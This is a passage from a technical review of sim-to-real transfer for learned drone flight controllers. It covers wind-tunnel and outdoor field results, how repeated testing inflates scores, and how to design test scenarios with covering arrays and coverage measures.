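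In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues trained a controller for the Skywalker X8, a small flying-wing drone, without any wind. They then tested it in simulated turbulence with steady winds of up to 23 metres per second, faster than the drone's normal airspeed of 18. The controller reached its target roll, pitch and airspeed in all 100 calm flights and in 92 of 100 flights in the strongest wind. A PID controller did so in 98 and 86 flights, respectively.

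The policy had not encountered the wind in training, but the test used the same aerodynamic model as training. Bøhn and colleagues said the central unanswered question was how severe the gap between simulation and reality is. They recommended testing the controller against errors in the aerodynamic model before any real flight.

### Three training methods in a wind tunnel

Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor (2022), in *Sim-to-real transfer for fixed-wing uncrewed aerial vehicle*, compared three ways of preparing a policy for a real aircraft. They mounted half a foam model aeroplane, with one wing, on the side wall of a wind tunnel so that it could only pitch up and down. A neural network with memory adjusted the elevator 20 times a second to follow a target pitch angle.

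They trained the first controller on a simple linear model of the aircraft's pitching motion. For the second, they added friction in the shaft on which the aircraft turned. For the third, they used the linear model without friction but added domain randomisation, which varied a constant pitching moment and three aerodynamic coefficients in each training flight, the coefficients by up to 40 percent either way.

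All three controllers followed the target in simulation. In the tunnel, the researchers tested each controller three times at each of six wind speeds from 10 to 20 metres per second. They then repeated the tests with weights added to the shaft, with an elevator of twice the area, and with an aileron fixed at 40 degrees. The table gives the results they present as typical.

| Trained on | Original aircraft | Added weights | Larger elevator | Deflected aileron |
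|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Steady error at 10 m/s, oscillation at 20 | Steady error, oscillation at 20 m/s | Steady error, oscillation at 20 m/s | Steady error |
| Model with friction | Followed the target | Good at 10 m/s, oscillation at 20 | Good at 10 m/s, oscillation at 20 | Steady error |
| Randomised linear model | Followed the target, with more lag | Followed the target | Followed the target | Followed the target |

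The elevator movements suggest why the first controller failed. To hold a pitch angle $\alpha$, the elevator has to be at the angle

$$\delta_e = -\frac{C_{M_0} + C_{M_\alpha}\alpha}{C_{M_{\delta_e}}}$$

where $C_{M_0}$ is the constant pitching moment, $C_{M_\alpha}$ the aircraft's tendency to return to its trimmed angle and $C_{M_{\delta_e}}$ the elevator's effectiveness, all as coefficients. For a pitch angle of 5 degrees, the original aircraft needs an elevator angle of about −24 degrees. With the aileron deflected, it needs about −33.

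The controller trained on the linear model moved the elevator in almost the same way on all four versions of the aircraft, even when the pitch angle was plainly wrong. Wada and colleagues wrote that it had "simply learned the simulation equilibrium conditions". This is another case of the stored lean, here on a real aircraft. Training with friction made the second controller more responsive, because the same elevator angle no longer always led to the same pitch angle. But it still didn't correct for the aileron. Only the randomised controller moved the elevator close to the angles the formula requires.

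This is good evidence that randomisation can teach a policy to use feedback, but weaker evidence that the policy works far outside its training range. Wada and colleagues point out that some altered coefficients exceeded that range. With the added weights, elevator effectiveness was 1.48 times the original value, above the training limit of 1.4. But the aircraft's inertia was also 1.32 times as large, so the ratio of the two, which determines how strongly the aircraft responds to the elevator, rose by only 12 percent. The larger elevator was 1.41 times as effective as the original, barely over the limit.

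A test report that gave only the average tracking error would have missed most of the difference between the friction-trained and randomised controllers. The friction-trained controller oscillated in strong wind, but its error averaged over all runs was only slightly larger than the randomised controller's. Rapid oscillation around the target can keep the average error small while wearing out the elevator's motor.

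### An octorotor in simulation and outdoors

Wada's model aircraft could move in only one way, whereas *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2024) compared complete flights. The aircraft was an octorotor (a drone with eight rotors) weighing about 10 kilograms. A classical autopilot flew it between waypoints. To counteract the wind, a learned policy changed the commanded horizontal velocity every half second, by up to 1 metre per second in each direction.

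The researchers trained the policy on a similar simulated octorotor in random winds, then made five real flights in Massachusetts. Four followed an E-shaped route, and the fifth followed a longer route with more complex turns. They estimated the wind by letting the aircraft drift at a constant altitude and measuring its average velocity. They then simulated the same routes in the estimated wind, with turbulence added.

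| Route | Flights | Mean deviation (m) | Largest deviation (m) | Time more than 2 m off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-shaped | Real | 1.18 | 4.62 | 15.9% |
| E-shaped | Simulated | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Longer | Real | 1.29 | 4.99 | 20.7% |
| Longer | Simulated | 0.54 | 2.04 | 0.2% |

The aircraft's deviations from its route were about 2.4 times as large in real flight as in simulation. Coursey and colleagues say this may be acceptable because the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres. On the longer flight, though, it came within about a centimetre of that limit and spent a fifth of the flight outside the 2-metre corridor used in simulation. The winds were also light, at roughly 1 metre per second for the E-shaped flight that the paper plots and 4 for the longer one.

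The real and simulated data differed most in the direction the aircraft faced. The simulated octorotor always faced the same way, while the real autopilot turned the aircraft towards its next waypoint. Two neural networks trained to reproduce or predict simulated flight data made their largest errors when the real aircraft flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated one.

That difference may not explain the extra deviation. The real octorotor did not stray much further from its route when flying south, where the mismatch was greatest. It was also a different model from the simulated one and had a different autopilot, and the simulated wind was only an estimate. A flight with the heading fixed would have helped separate these causes. Because the policy was active in all five flights, the results don't show whether it reduced or increased the deviation.

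### Field tests of a flying wing

Bøhn's group flew its next controller outdoors on the X8. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that moves the control surfaces directly to follow commanded roll and pitch angles. The simulator used wind tunnel measurements of the X8, and training varied both the aircraft's parameters and the wind. The main flights took place over two days at a Norwegian airfield. The mean wind was below 4 metres per second on the first day and about 12.5 on the second, or 70 percent of the drone's cruising speed.

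The controller followed its commands about as well as the PID controller in ArduPlane, a widely used autopilot, apart from a steady error. The aircraft was damaged after the PID tests, so on the second day the learned controller flew it with a replacement wing held on with duct tape. That makes its performance more impressive, but it also means the two controllers didn't fly quite the same aircraft.

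The researchers made several corrections to reach that point. In the first field tests, the aircraft oscillated so badly that they had to halve the controller's outputs to keep it in the air. It had not oscillated this way in the simulator. They suspected that the simulator overestimated the aircraft's natural damping in pitch, so they cut the simulated damping to a tenth, which helped only somewhat.

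They then turned to the real delay, which they estimated at 10 milliseconds. When they raised the delay in simulation for a controller trained at that value, similar oscillations appeared. A new controller trained with a delay of 100 milliseconds flew almost without oscillation. Bøhn and colleagues believe that 100 milliseconds is well above the true delay, so training with it may also have compensated for some other error. Wada's group saw something similar in its 2021 tunnel tests, where the measured communication delay was usually about 15 milliseconds but the controllers behaved as though the total delay was between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

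In another fault, which closely resembled the stored lean, the aircraft rolled more slowly to the left than to the right. Bøhn and colleagues traced this to the simulated propeller, which twisted the aircraft more strongly than the real one did. The policy had learned to counteract a twist that was mostly absent in flight. In a brief flight test, the aircraft rolled more evenly under a controller trained without the simulated twist.

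The steady error was harder to remove. In simulation, the policy had no consistent error. It received a running total of its past errors, which a PID controller uses to eliminate this kind of offset, but in level flight its response to that total was about a tenth as strong as the PID controller's and had the opposite sign. The researchers caution that this figure doesn't fully describe the response, which changes for larger totals. They suggest overfitting to the simulator as a possible cause. Several changes to the training failed to eliminate the error, so they compensated for it by adjusting the commanded angles.

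The performance of Bøhn and colleagues' controller levelled off after about 40,000 time steps of training. That is only about 45 full-length flights, each with its own random version of the aircraft. A controller trained for a quarter as long still flew stably, although it couldn't follow the most aggressive manoeuvres. Bøhn and colleagues suggest that short training gives a controller less time to overfit to the simulator, but they say this needs further evidence. One way to test the idea would be to fly controllers trained for different lengths of time.

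### The limits of wide randomisation

One response is to randomise every parameter widely enough to include the real aircraft's values. The wind tunnel results partly support this. The randomised controller coped with friction even though its training had none, so varying some parameters can protect against errors in others. Ferede and colleagues' results with racing drones also support it, since the policies trained without variation failed on the aircraft they were meant for.

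But training over wide ranges can make a policy cautious, especially one without memory, which can't distinguish a sluggish aircraft from a responsive one. Bøhn and colleagues found that a version of their controller given only the current measurements never learned to hold the commanded angles consistently, while versions also given recent measurements did.

Memory doesn't remove all of the performance loss. The randomised controller in the wind tunnel had memory but still lagged more than the one trained on the friction model. Training with long delays had a similar effect in Wada and colleagues' 2021 experiment, where all the networks also had memory. The networks trained this way didn't oscillate, but they moved the elevator so gently that at low wind speeds friction stopped the aircraft short of its target.

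Randomisation also covers only what someone thought to vary. Coursey and colleagues varied the wind and the direction of flight and checked the controller with different rotor orientations, but they assumed they could fix the octorotor's heading. Widening the ranges of the conditions they varied would not have exposed that assumption.

Even a randomized parameter can cause trouble if its range excludes the real value. Suppose a real propeller produces almost no twist, but the simulator draws values between 60 and 140 percent of a large overestimate. The twist then has the same direction in every training flight, and training rewards the policy for storing a correction for the average. Widening a range cannot fix every error. If the simulator's drag grows in proportion to wind speed but real drag grows with its square, changing the drag coefficient can match the two at one wind speed but not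 at every speed. The designer would have to train with both formulas.

### What other kinds of test add

A second simulator can expose a policy's reliance on the first if its equations differ where the first simulator's are wrong. Wada and colleagues (2021) tested their controllers in two simulations. The linear one, with a delay of 250 milliseconds, reproduced most of the oscillations seen in the wind tunnel but not the steady errors. When they added friction to the simulation, it reproduced the steady error of a controller trained with a long delay. Such tests are easy to run and can isolate one cause at a time. But two simulators written from the same textbook may share mistakes, such as treating the aircraft as rigid or applying the wind at a single point.

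A wind tunnel replaces the simulator's equations with real air, motors and delays, and the tester can still set the wind speed and repeat a run. But the mounting adds errors. Much of the friction that made Wada's controllers fail came from the shaft holding the aircraft, which a free-flying aeroplane doesn't have. The experiment therefore shows how each training method handles an effect missing from its simulator, but it doesn't show that friction would matter in flight. The wind was also constant during each run, and the aircraft could not roll, turn or lose height. A drone flying freely in a tunnel, as in the Caltech tests, needs no mounting but has little room to manoeuvre.

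Outdoor flight tests the controller on the whole aircraft, with its actual autopilot and in natural gusts. It exposed the X8's uneven roll and the octorotor's changing heading. The tester can choose the day but can't set or repeat the wind, and often has only the aircraft's own estimate of it. The site and season largely determine the air density and temperature, so two days at one airfield add almost no evidence about thin air. For safety, a human pilot could take control of the X8 at any time and handled its take-offs and landings, so those flights didn't test the learned controller in either phase.

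Outdoor flights are also few, so researchers may be tempted to use each one both to improve the controller and as evidence that it works. Bøhn and colleagues adjusted their simulator and training after flight experiments, which is a sensible way to find errors. But a good result in the same conditions afterward is partly a check that the correction worked. Only tests in new conditions can show whether it fixed more than the fault they had seen.

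## How repeated testing on the same scenarios inflates results

A developer can fit a controller to its test flights even if it never trains on them, a problem called test-set overfitting. Suppose an engineer flies two versions of a controller in the same 50 scenarios and keeps the one with the better score. That choice passes some information about the 50 scenarios into the design. After many such choices, the controller suits those scenarios better than the rest of its operating domain, so its score overstates how well it performs across that domain.

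### Twenty equal controllers

Suppose a team tests twenty controllers, each with a true success rate of 90 percent across the operating domain, and draws 50 scenarios independently for each one. A controller succeeds in 45 flights on average, but luck typically moves its score up or down by about two flights. The highest of the twenty scores averages 48.5 successes, or 97 percent, and the chance that at least one controller gets a perfect score is about one in ten.

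If the team then flies the winning controller in 50 new scenarios, the controller's expected score is 90 percent again. From the first test, the team would estimate that it fails in 3 flights out of 100, but it actually fails in 10.

The table gives the average score of the best controller for other numbers of controllers and scenarios. The true success rate is always 90 percent.

| Controllers compared | 50 scenarios each | 500 scenarios each | 5,000 scenarios each |
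|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.7% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| 20 | 97.0% | 92.4% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 93.2% | 91.0% |

The selection bias is the amount by which the best score exceeds the true rate. For large tests, it is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)\ln k}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true success rate, $k$ the number of controllers and $n$ the number of scenarios each one flies. The formula overstates the bias in small tests, giving 10 points instead of 7 for the twenty controllers, but it shows the pattern. Because of the logarithm, going from 20 controllers to 400 raises the bias by only about 40 percent. Flying four times as many scenarios halves it.

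In practice, all twenty controllers would probably fly the same 50 scenarios. A violent gust in one scenario might cause most of the controllers to fail, so their scores would be correlated and would differ less by luck. The selection bias would then be smaller. But if the 50 scenarios happened to be easy, all twenty scores would be too high, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

### Why feedback speeds up overfitting

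The twenty controllers existed before the test began, but developers more often test one version and use the results to design the next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that testing this way can require many more samples. If the questions are fixed in advance, the number of test samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. If each question can depend on earlier answers and the tester simply reports averages, it can grow in direct proportion to the number of questions.

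To adapt one of their examples to flight, suppose a controller has 20 settings, such as reward weights, and a developer can move each one up or down. None has any effect on average, but each helps or hurts any one flight by a random amount. The developer measures every setting's effect on the same 50 flights, moves each in the direction that looked better, and tests the combination on those flights again. Each chosen direction happened to help on these 50 flights, and the combination adds those chance gains together.

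For $d$ settings and $n$ flights, the average false improvement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi n}}$$

in units of the standard deviation of the score from flight to flight. That is 0.50 for 20 settings and 50 flights. Picking the best of 20 finished controllers from a fixed list would give a false improvement of only 0.26. With 80 settings, the figure rises to 1.0, compared with 0.34 for a fixed list of 80. A single round of feedback is enough to produce this difference.

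### How test results get into the design

In a later paper, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list common ways in which analysts reuse test data. They include tuning settings, deciding when to stop, making choices after seeing results, and reporting only the best of many attempts. Each has an equivalent in flight control:

- Designers often find reward weights by trial. If they judge each trial by the test flights, the weights come to suit those flights.
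- A team may train with many seeds and keep the best policy. The twenty equal controllers could be twenty seeds of one training method.
- A team may try a figure-eight and a square, then report only the figure-eight because the controller tracked it better. Here the team has selected the test instead of the controller.
- A team may drop the hardest winds. This is reasonable if the wind is faster than the drone's top speed and the team sets the limit in advance. If the team sets the limit after seeing which flights crashed, the success rate is too high for the range it originally meant to test.
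- A policy's score fluctuates during training. Testing it every few minutes and keeping the version with the best test score turns one training run into dozens of candidates.
- When a benchmark's failures are public, later teams can repair those particular failures. The benchmark score then rises faster than reliability in the rest of the operating domain.

None of this requires bad faith.

### Unequal tuning in published comparisons

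Choices like these can also favour one controller over another. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) studied comparisons between learned and geometric controllers for quadrotors. Their survey includes four earlier papers that compared a learned policy with a classical baseline, and in all four the researchers had optimised the policy for a stated objective but had not done the same for the baseline. They say researchers commonly tune a classical controller's gains near hover and then use the same gains on fast trajectories.

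A fairer comparison in simulation used an automatic tuner to adjust the geometric controller's eight gains. The tuner maximised the same reward that the policy trained on, using the same family of curved paths. Both controllers also received the next ten points of the path. A geometric controller uses these points to anticipate turns, but several earlier baselines did not receive them.

The researchers then flew each controller on 1,000 random paths, using a plain quadrotor and one with a rigid arm whose tip had to follow the path. The table gives the average position error.

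| Comparison | Learned policy (m) | Geometric controller (m) |
|---|---|---|
| With arm, geometric gains tuned by hand | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| With arm, both optimised | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Plain quadrotor, both optimised | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Plain quadrotor, realistic motors in tuning and test | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Plain quadrotor, realistic motors in test only | 0.86 | 0.23 |

On the quadrotor with an arm, automatically tuning the geometric controller removed about 60 percent of the learned policy's advantage in position error. The policy's average reward, out of a maximum of 15, was 13.62, which was higher than the hand-tuned controller's 13.49 but lower than the automatically tuned controller's 13.79. On the plain quadrotor, the policy's position error was about 25 percent lower than the geometric controller's even after this tuning.

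The last row shows that the choice of test simulator can matter more than the tuning. Both controllers had been optimised in a simulator without motor delay or motor limits. When the test simulator included them, the policy went from performing better than the other controller to performing much worse. Kunapuli and colleagues think the policy had overfitted to the simple simulator by learning abrupt commands that real motors can't follow.

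The choice of task also affects the comparison. The policy recovered faster from an initial disturbance but kept a small steady error, while the geometric controller's error shrank almost to nothing, so short flights favour the policy and long ones the geometric controller. In a ball-catching test with 1.09 seconds to reach each ball, the policy caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 37 percent. With 1.99 seconds, the rates were 99 and 97 percent. A researcher who chose the time limit after seeing these results could report a large advantage for the policy or almost none.

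The choice of baseline had a similar effect in Huang's cross-test. The learned policies looked excellent when compared with a PID controller that used borrowed gains, but inaccurate when compared with a tuned geometric controller.

New scenarios wouldn't correct most of these biases. A geometric controller tuned for hovering is at the same disadvantage on new fast paths as on the original ones. Readers therefore need to know how much tuning each controller received and on which tasks, as well as whether the test flights were new.

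### Evidence that overfitting is often mild

The theory describes the worst case, and overfitting in practice is often much milder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had studied intensely for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and ran a decade's worth of image classifiers on them.

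Every classifier did worse on the new images, though their ranking hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The pattern of these drops does not fit test-set overfitting. Later classifiers came after more years of tuning on the same test images, so overfitting should have lowered their accuracy more. Instead, the best classifiers lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the top one fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, and a much weaker one from 85.6 to 73.1.

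Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. This is reassuring about repeated testing, but it also means that even careful researchers following written instructions produced a test that was more than 10 points harder. Two teams writing flight scenarios to the same specification could easily produce a difference of that size, and a controller's score would then depend on which team wrote its test.

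Prediction competitions on the website Kaggle give a more direct check. Entrants see their scores on a public test set throughout, while a private set determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private rankings in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

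*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle physics competition with nearly 2,000 participants. One team led the public ranking after adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, but finished eighth on the private data.

### Do flight tests resemble these competitions?

Repeated testing can inflate results much more on a test with tens of flights than on a simulated test with thousands of scenarios. If a controller's true success rate is 90 percent, luck typically moves its score by 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 test cases and by about 4 points on 50. Choosing the best of 1,000 equally good controllers would inflate the score by about 1 point on the larger test. On the smaller test, the best score would almost certainly be perfect.

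Real flight tests are often even smaller. Ferede and colleagues flew each racing policy three times per drone, and Coursey and colleagues made five flights in total.

*MS MARCO* (2021) examines a search engine benchmark with a public test of 5,793 queries and a private one of 45. The system that led on the public test had an expected rank of third or fourth on the private one, depending on the measure, and its rank there was less certain. With so few private queries, it is hard to tell whether overfitting or chance caused the drop.

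Some features of flight testing reduce the risk of inflated results. Real flights are expensive, so a team may compare only a handful of controllers, and with few candidates, luck inflates the best score less. Tracking error also gives more information per flight than a pass or fail. The risk is probably greatest with a small, fixed set of simulated scenarios. These cost almost nothing to rerun, so a team can easily use the same 50 for hundreds of design choices.

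### Sealed scenarios and fresh draws

The simplest remedy is to set some scenarios aside and fly them only after the design is final. A team that can make 100 flights and reserves 50 this way has only 50 left for finding faults during development. If it then changes the design in response to the reserved flights, they no longer count as held-out tests. Using new flights for every round of feedback is safer, but 100 flights spread over 20 rounds would leave only five per round.

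Safety also conflicts with keeping scenarios sealed, because the team can't ignore a crash in one of them. The sensible course is to repair the fault, use that scenario as a permanent check, and draw new scenarios for the next independent test.

In simulation, fresh scenarios take little effort to produce if a program can generate them. For example, Zhang and colleagues' test suite assembles each path from short segments with random speeds, accelerations and durations, within limits that the quadrotor can fly. It can also vary a payload's mass and position and when the quadrotor picks it up or drops it. A flight fails if the quadrotor is ever more than 5 metres from its intended position. A developer could publish such a generator and its ranges in advance, then let someone else choose the random seed after the design is final.

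Some draws of test scenarios are harder than others, so a fair comparison requires rerunning the older controllers on each new draw. New draws also can't reveal a weakness to any condition that the scenario generator holds constant. On real aircraft, each new scenario requires another flight, and testers can't randomize the wind outdoors.

### Limiting what developers learn

Another approach is to keep the same test set but reveal less about the results. The leaderboard proposed in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) announces a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best score, so the developer learns nothing from small, lucky gains.

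In the practical version, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two entries. Suppose that in a 50-flight test, a new controller succeeds on two flights that the previous best controller failed, and adds no new failures. The difference exceeds the margin, so the developer gets a new score. If it succeeds on five of those failed flights but adds three new failures, the net gain is still two, but the difference varies more from flight to flight. This makes the margin larger than the gain, so the developer sees only the old score, even if the new controller is slightly better.

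Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a deliberate attack. They submitted random answers to a test with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, kept the submissions that scored at least 50 percent, and combined them by majority vote. The combination was still random guesswork, but an ordinary leaderboard scored it well above 50 percent. The Ladder's estimate stayed within the range that luck would produce for a fixed list of guesses. By contrast, little overfitting occurred in a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 entries and 3,600 public test cases, and the Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's own system. They suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild because analysts who check only whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

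The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is of little use for a small flight test. Blum and Hardt's formula requires about 28,000 scenarios to keep the error within 10 percentage points over 20 submissions with 95 percent confidence. The formula covers the worst case, so the method may still help with far fewer. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one participant submits from several accounts, the required number of test cases grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams that share their results pose a similar problem.

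Thresholdout, from the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, compares each result on the developer's own data with the result on the sealed data. If the two roughly agree, the developer learns only that they agree. If they don't, the developer receives the sealed-data result with random noise added. Either method makes debugging harder, because an engineer needs the flight log to fix the cause of a crash, and a log reveals far more about a scenario than a score does.

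### Fixed criteria and independent testers

A team can limit its freedom to adjust a test after seeing the results by publishing its test plan before the first test flight. For a wind test, the plan should list the aircraft, routes, wind limits, number of seeds, definition of failure and rule for choosing the final policy. It should also cover how to treat a flight if the wind drops or a sensor fails, since otherwise the team can decide whether to count the flight after seeing its result. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang reports having fixed the assessment statistics in advance, which prevents choosing the most flattering measure later.

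A fixed plan can also commit the team to a poor measure. If the team discovers halfway through that average error doesn't reveal a dangerous oscillation, it should report the oscillation and say that the original plan didn't include it. The team then needs new flights to test the new criterion independently.

An independent tester can keep the scenarios secret and enforce the test plan. This takes money and time, and the developer has to hand over a controller that someone else can install and fly. The tester must also limit feedback and resubmissions. If the tester reports every failure in detail and accepts unlimited resubmissions, the developer can fit the controller to the secret scenarios without seeing the complete list.

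## How to choose test conditions and search for failures

Secret scenarios are of little use if they leave out the conditions in which a controller fails. To find those conditions, a tester can spread flights across the operating domain using a plan made in advance, or run a failure search, in which a program uses the results of earlier flights to choose the next ones.

### Seven factors for a delivery drone

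Suppose a delivery drone weighs 3 kilograms empty and carries parcels of up to 1 kilogram. Its manufacturer describes the operating domain with seven factors and picks five levels of each.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Mean wind at 10 metres | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 m/s |
| Wind direction relative to the drone's course | 0, 45, 90, 135, 180° |
| Turbulence intensity | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25% |
| Pressure altitude | 0, 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 m |
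| Temperature | −5, 5, 15, 25, 35 °C |
| Payload mass | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 kg |
| Payload position, behind or ahead of centre | −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 cm |

The table lists winds from one side only, on the assumption that the policy handles left and right equally well. This assumption is worth checking separately, because the X8 that Bøhn and colleagues flew rolled more slowly to the left.

Testing seven factors at five levels each gives $5^7 = 78{,}125$ combinations. At five minutes per flight, flying each combination once in a real aircraft would take about nine months of continuous flying. A simulator running a hundred times faster than real time would take less than three days, but it would still test each combination with only one random sequence of gusts.

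### A failure that needs three factors

Suppose the policy has learned to descend to each delivery at 5.4 metres per second and to brake at full thrust from a height of 5 metres, whatever the air and the load. In standard sea-level air, the rotors can lift 7 kilograms. If $\sigma$ is the air density relative to that standard and $m_p$ the payload mass in kilograms, the thrust-to-weight ratio $r$ and the braking distance $d$ in metres are

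$$r = \frac{7\sigma}{3 + m_p} \qquad d = \frac{v^2}{2g(r-1)} \approx \frac{1.5}{r-1}$$

where $v$ is the speed of descent and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores drag and motor delay. The drone hits the ground if $r$ is below 1.3.

With half a kilogram on board at 1,000 metres and 15 °C, the ratio is 1.77 and the drone stops with 3.1 metres to spare. With a full kilogram at 2,000 metres and 35 °C, the ratio is 1.28 and the drone needs 5.3 metres to stop, so it hits the ground. The drone would stop in time if the payload, altitude or temperature were one level lower. For simplicity, this example assumes that the other four factors don't affect the failure.

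### Which test plans would meet it

The full grid triggers the failure 625 times, once for each combination of levels of the four irrelevant factors. The table compares the grid with plans that use fewer tests. The middle columns show the share of all two-factor and three-factor level combinations that each plan includes.

| Plan | Flights | Pairs | Triples | Meets the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
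| Full grid | 78,125 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| One factor at a time | 29 | 36% | 10% | No |
| Pairwise covering array | At least 25 | 100% | 20% or slightly more | About a one-in-five chance |
| Three-way covering array | At least 125 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Latin hypercube | 125 | Over 99%* | About 65%* | About a 0.5% chance |
| Weather and delivery records | 1,000 | Varies | Varies | About a 5% chance |

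*Counting a level as met if a flight falls in the corresponding fifth of the factor's range.

One-factor-at-a-time testing changes one factor per flight and keeps the others at their middle levels. The smallest clearance in the 29 flights is 2.3 metres, with the heaviest parcel. Braking distance grows faster and faster as the thrust reserve shrinks, so payload, altitude and heat reduce clearance more together than the sum of their separate effects. Adding up the separate losses therefore overestimates the clearance with all three at their worst, predicting that the drone would still stop 1.2 metres above the ground.

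A covering array is a set of flights that includes every combination of levels for any two factors (pairwise) or any three (three-way) at least once. Each flight of the seven-factor drone includes 21 pairs of levels, so a few flights can cover many pairs. With five levels per factor, two factors have 25 combinations and three have 125, so a pairwise array needs at least 25 flights and a three-way array at least 125. Arrays that small exist only for up to six factors, so the drone needs somewhat more flights.

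A pairwise array will include heat with altitude, heat with a heavy parcel, and altitude with a heavy parcel, but these may occur in three different flights, so the array could miss a failure that needs all three conditions at once. A three-way array could likewise miss a failure that needs four factors.

Latin hypercube sampling uses continuous ranges instead of levels. For 125 flights, it divides each range into 125 equal strips, uses every strip once and combines the factors at random. This produces 125 different temperatures and 125 different winds, which is useful when nobody knows which factors matter or where between the levels failures occur. But the braking failure occurs in an extreme corner of the altitude, temperature and payload ranges, which is about one part in 25,000 of their combined volume. The grid finds it easily only because its levels include the ends of each range.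 Adding the 128 combinations of extreme values to the Latin hypercube would catch this failure.

In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, Tasim and Sun used Latin hypercube sampling to choose the mean wind, wind direction, turbulence intensity, shear, veer, turbulence period and altitude for level flights. They used a separate random seed for the evaluation flights. Because they kept air density fixed, no number of samples would have revealed a failure like the one above.

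When sampling from records, the tester draws each flight's weather from an hour that actually occurred, so wind, temperature and pressure appear in realistic combinations. The tester can also draw payloads from past orders. Suppose one flight in twenty serves a town at 2,000 metres, the temperature there reaches 35 °C in 1 percent of flight hours, and one parcel in ten weighs a kilogram. If these are independent, one flight in 20,000 combines all three and meets the failure, so 1,000 sampled flights would probably miss it. A company making 1,000 deliveries a day would meet it once every 20 days on average, mostly in summer.

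Tests based on records show how the drone will perform on typical days, while a three-way array covers difficult combinations even if they are rare. A sensible plan for this drone would use both. Regulators may also require specific conditions, which the tester would add to either set.

### Measuring coverage

The number of scenarios is a poor measure of coverage. Ten thousand flights at one setting, each with different gusts, cover only 21 of the drone's 525 possible pairs of condition values, or 4 percent. Huang's 7,290 flights in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* likewise gave no information about conditions other than the 27 tested.

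A tester can report three better measures. The first is the share of factor combinations covered, which is the number of pairs or triples of factor levels in the test set divided by the number possible. This share is easy to calculate but depends on the levels chosen. With only two levels per factor, 100 percent coverage would leave everything between the extremes untested.

The largest untested gap shows how far a condition in the domain can be from the nearest test. If every factor runs from 0 to 1, the gap is

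$$g = \max_x \min_i \max_j |x_j - x_{ij}|$$

where $x$ is any condition in the domain, $i$ numbers the test flights and $j$ the factors. For one-factor-at-a-time testing, the gap is 0.5, or half of a factor's range. For the full grid, it is 0.125, so no condition is more than 1 metre per second of wind, 250 metres of altitude and 5 °C from a tested one, with similar limits for the other factors.

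With seven factors, a tester needs at least 128 flights to reduce the gap to a quarter of each range, and at least 16,384 to reduce it to an eighth, no matter how the flights are chosen. A tester with a few hundred flights has to accept wide gaps or show that some of the factors don't matter.

The share of expected flight hours represented weights each group of conditions by how often the drone will fly in it. If $h_c$ is the expected number of hours in group $c$,

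$$C_h = \frac{\sum_{c\ \text{tested}} h_c}{\sum_{\text{all}\ c} h_c}$$

This measure can be high even when a dangerous condition is untested. In the example above, a test set could represent 99.995 percent of expected flight time and still miss the braking failure. The measure also depends on how broadly the tester defines the groups. A group with one flight counts as much as a group with a hundred, although one flight is rarely enough to estimate a failure rate.

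### Removing impossible combinations

An empty drone has no payload position, so 12,500 of the 78,125 grid entries are repeats. If air density were added as an eighth factor, most entries would violate the gas law and so be physically impossible.

Impossible combinations of test conditions inflate coverage and waste flights. They can also produce failures that no real drone will have, and fixing those failures may make the controller worse in real conditions. Engineers must give the constraints to the program that generates the covering array before it runs, because deleting impossible runs afterward can also remove valid pairs from the test set.

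To deal with this problem, Zhang and colleagues' simulator changes a quadrotor's size by drawing a new arm length and scaling mass with the cube of that length, inertia with the fifth power and drag with the square. An arm 20 percent longer gives 1.73 times the mass and 2.49 times the inertia. Drawing mass and inertia independently could produce a lighter aircraft with more inertia. After scaling, the simulator varies every parameter by up to 20 percent, since real aircraft don't follow the scaling rules exactly.

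Tasim and Sun limited wind in a similar way. They lowered the maximum reference wind when the sampled shear was strong, so that the mean wind at the drone's altitude stayed within 20 metres per second. With a shear exponent of 1/7, the limit allows a reference wind of up to 14.9 metres per second for a flight at 80 metres but only 11.1 for one at 600 metres. A coverage figure for such a test set should count only the combinations of wind, shear and altitude that the limit allows.

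### How a failure search works

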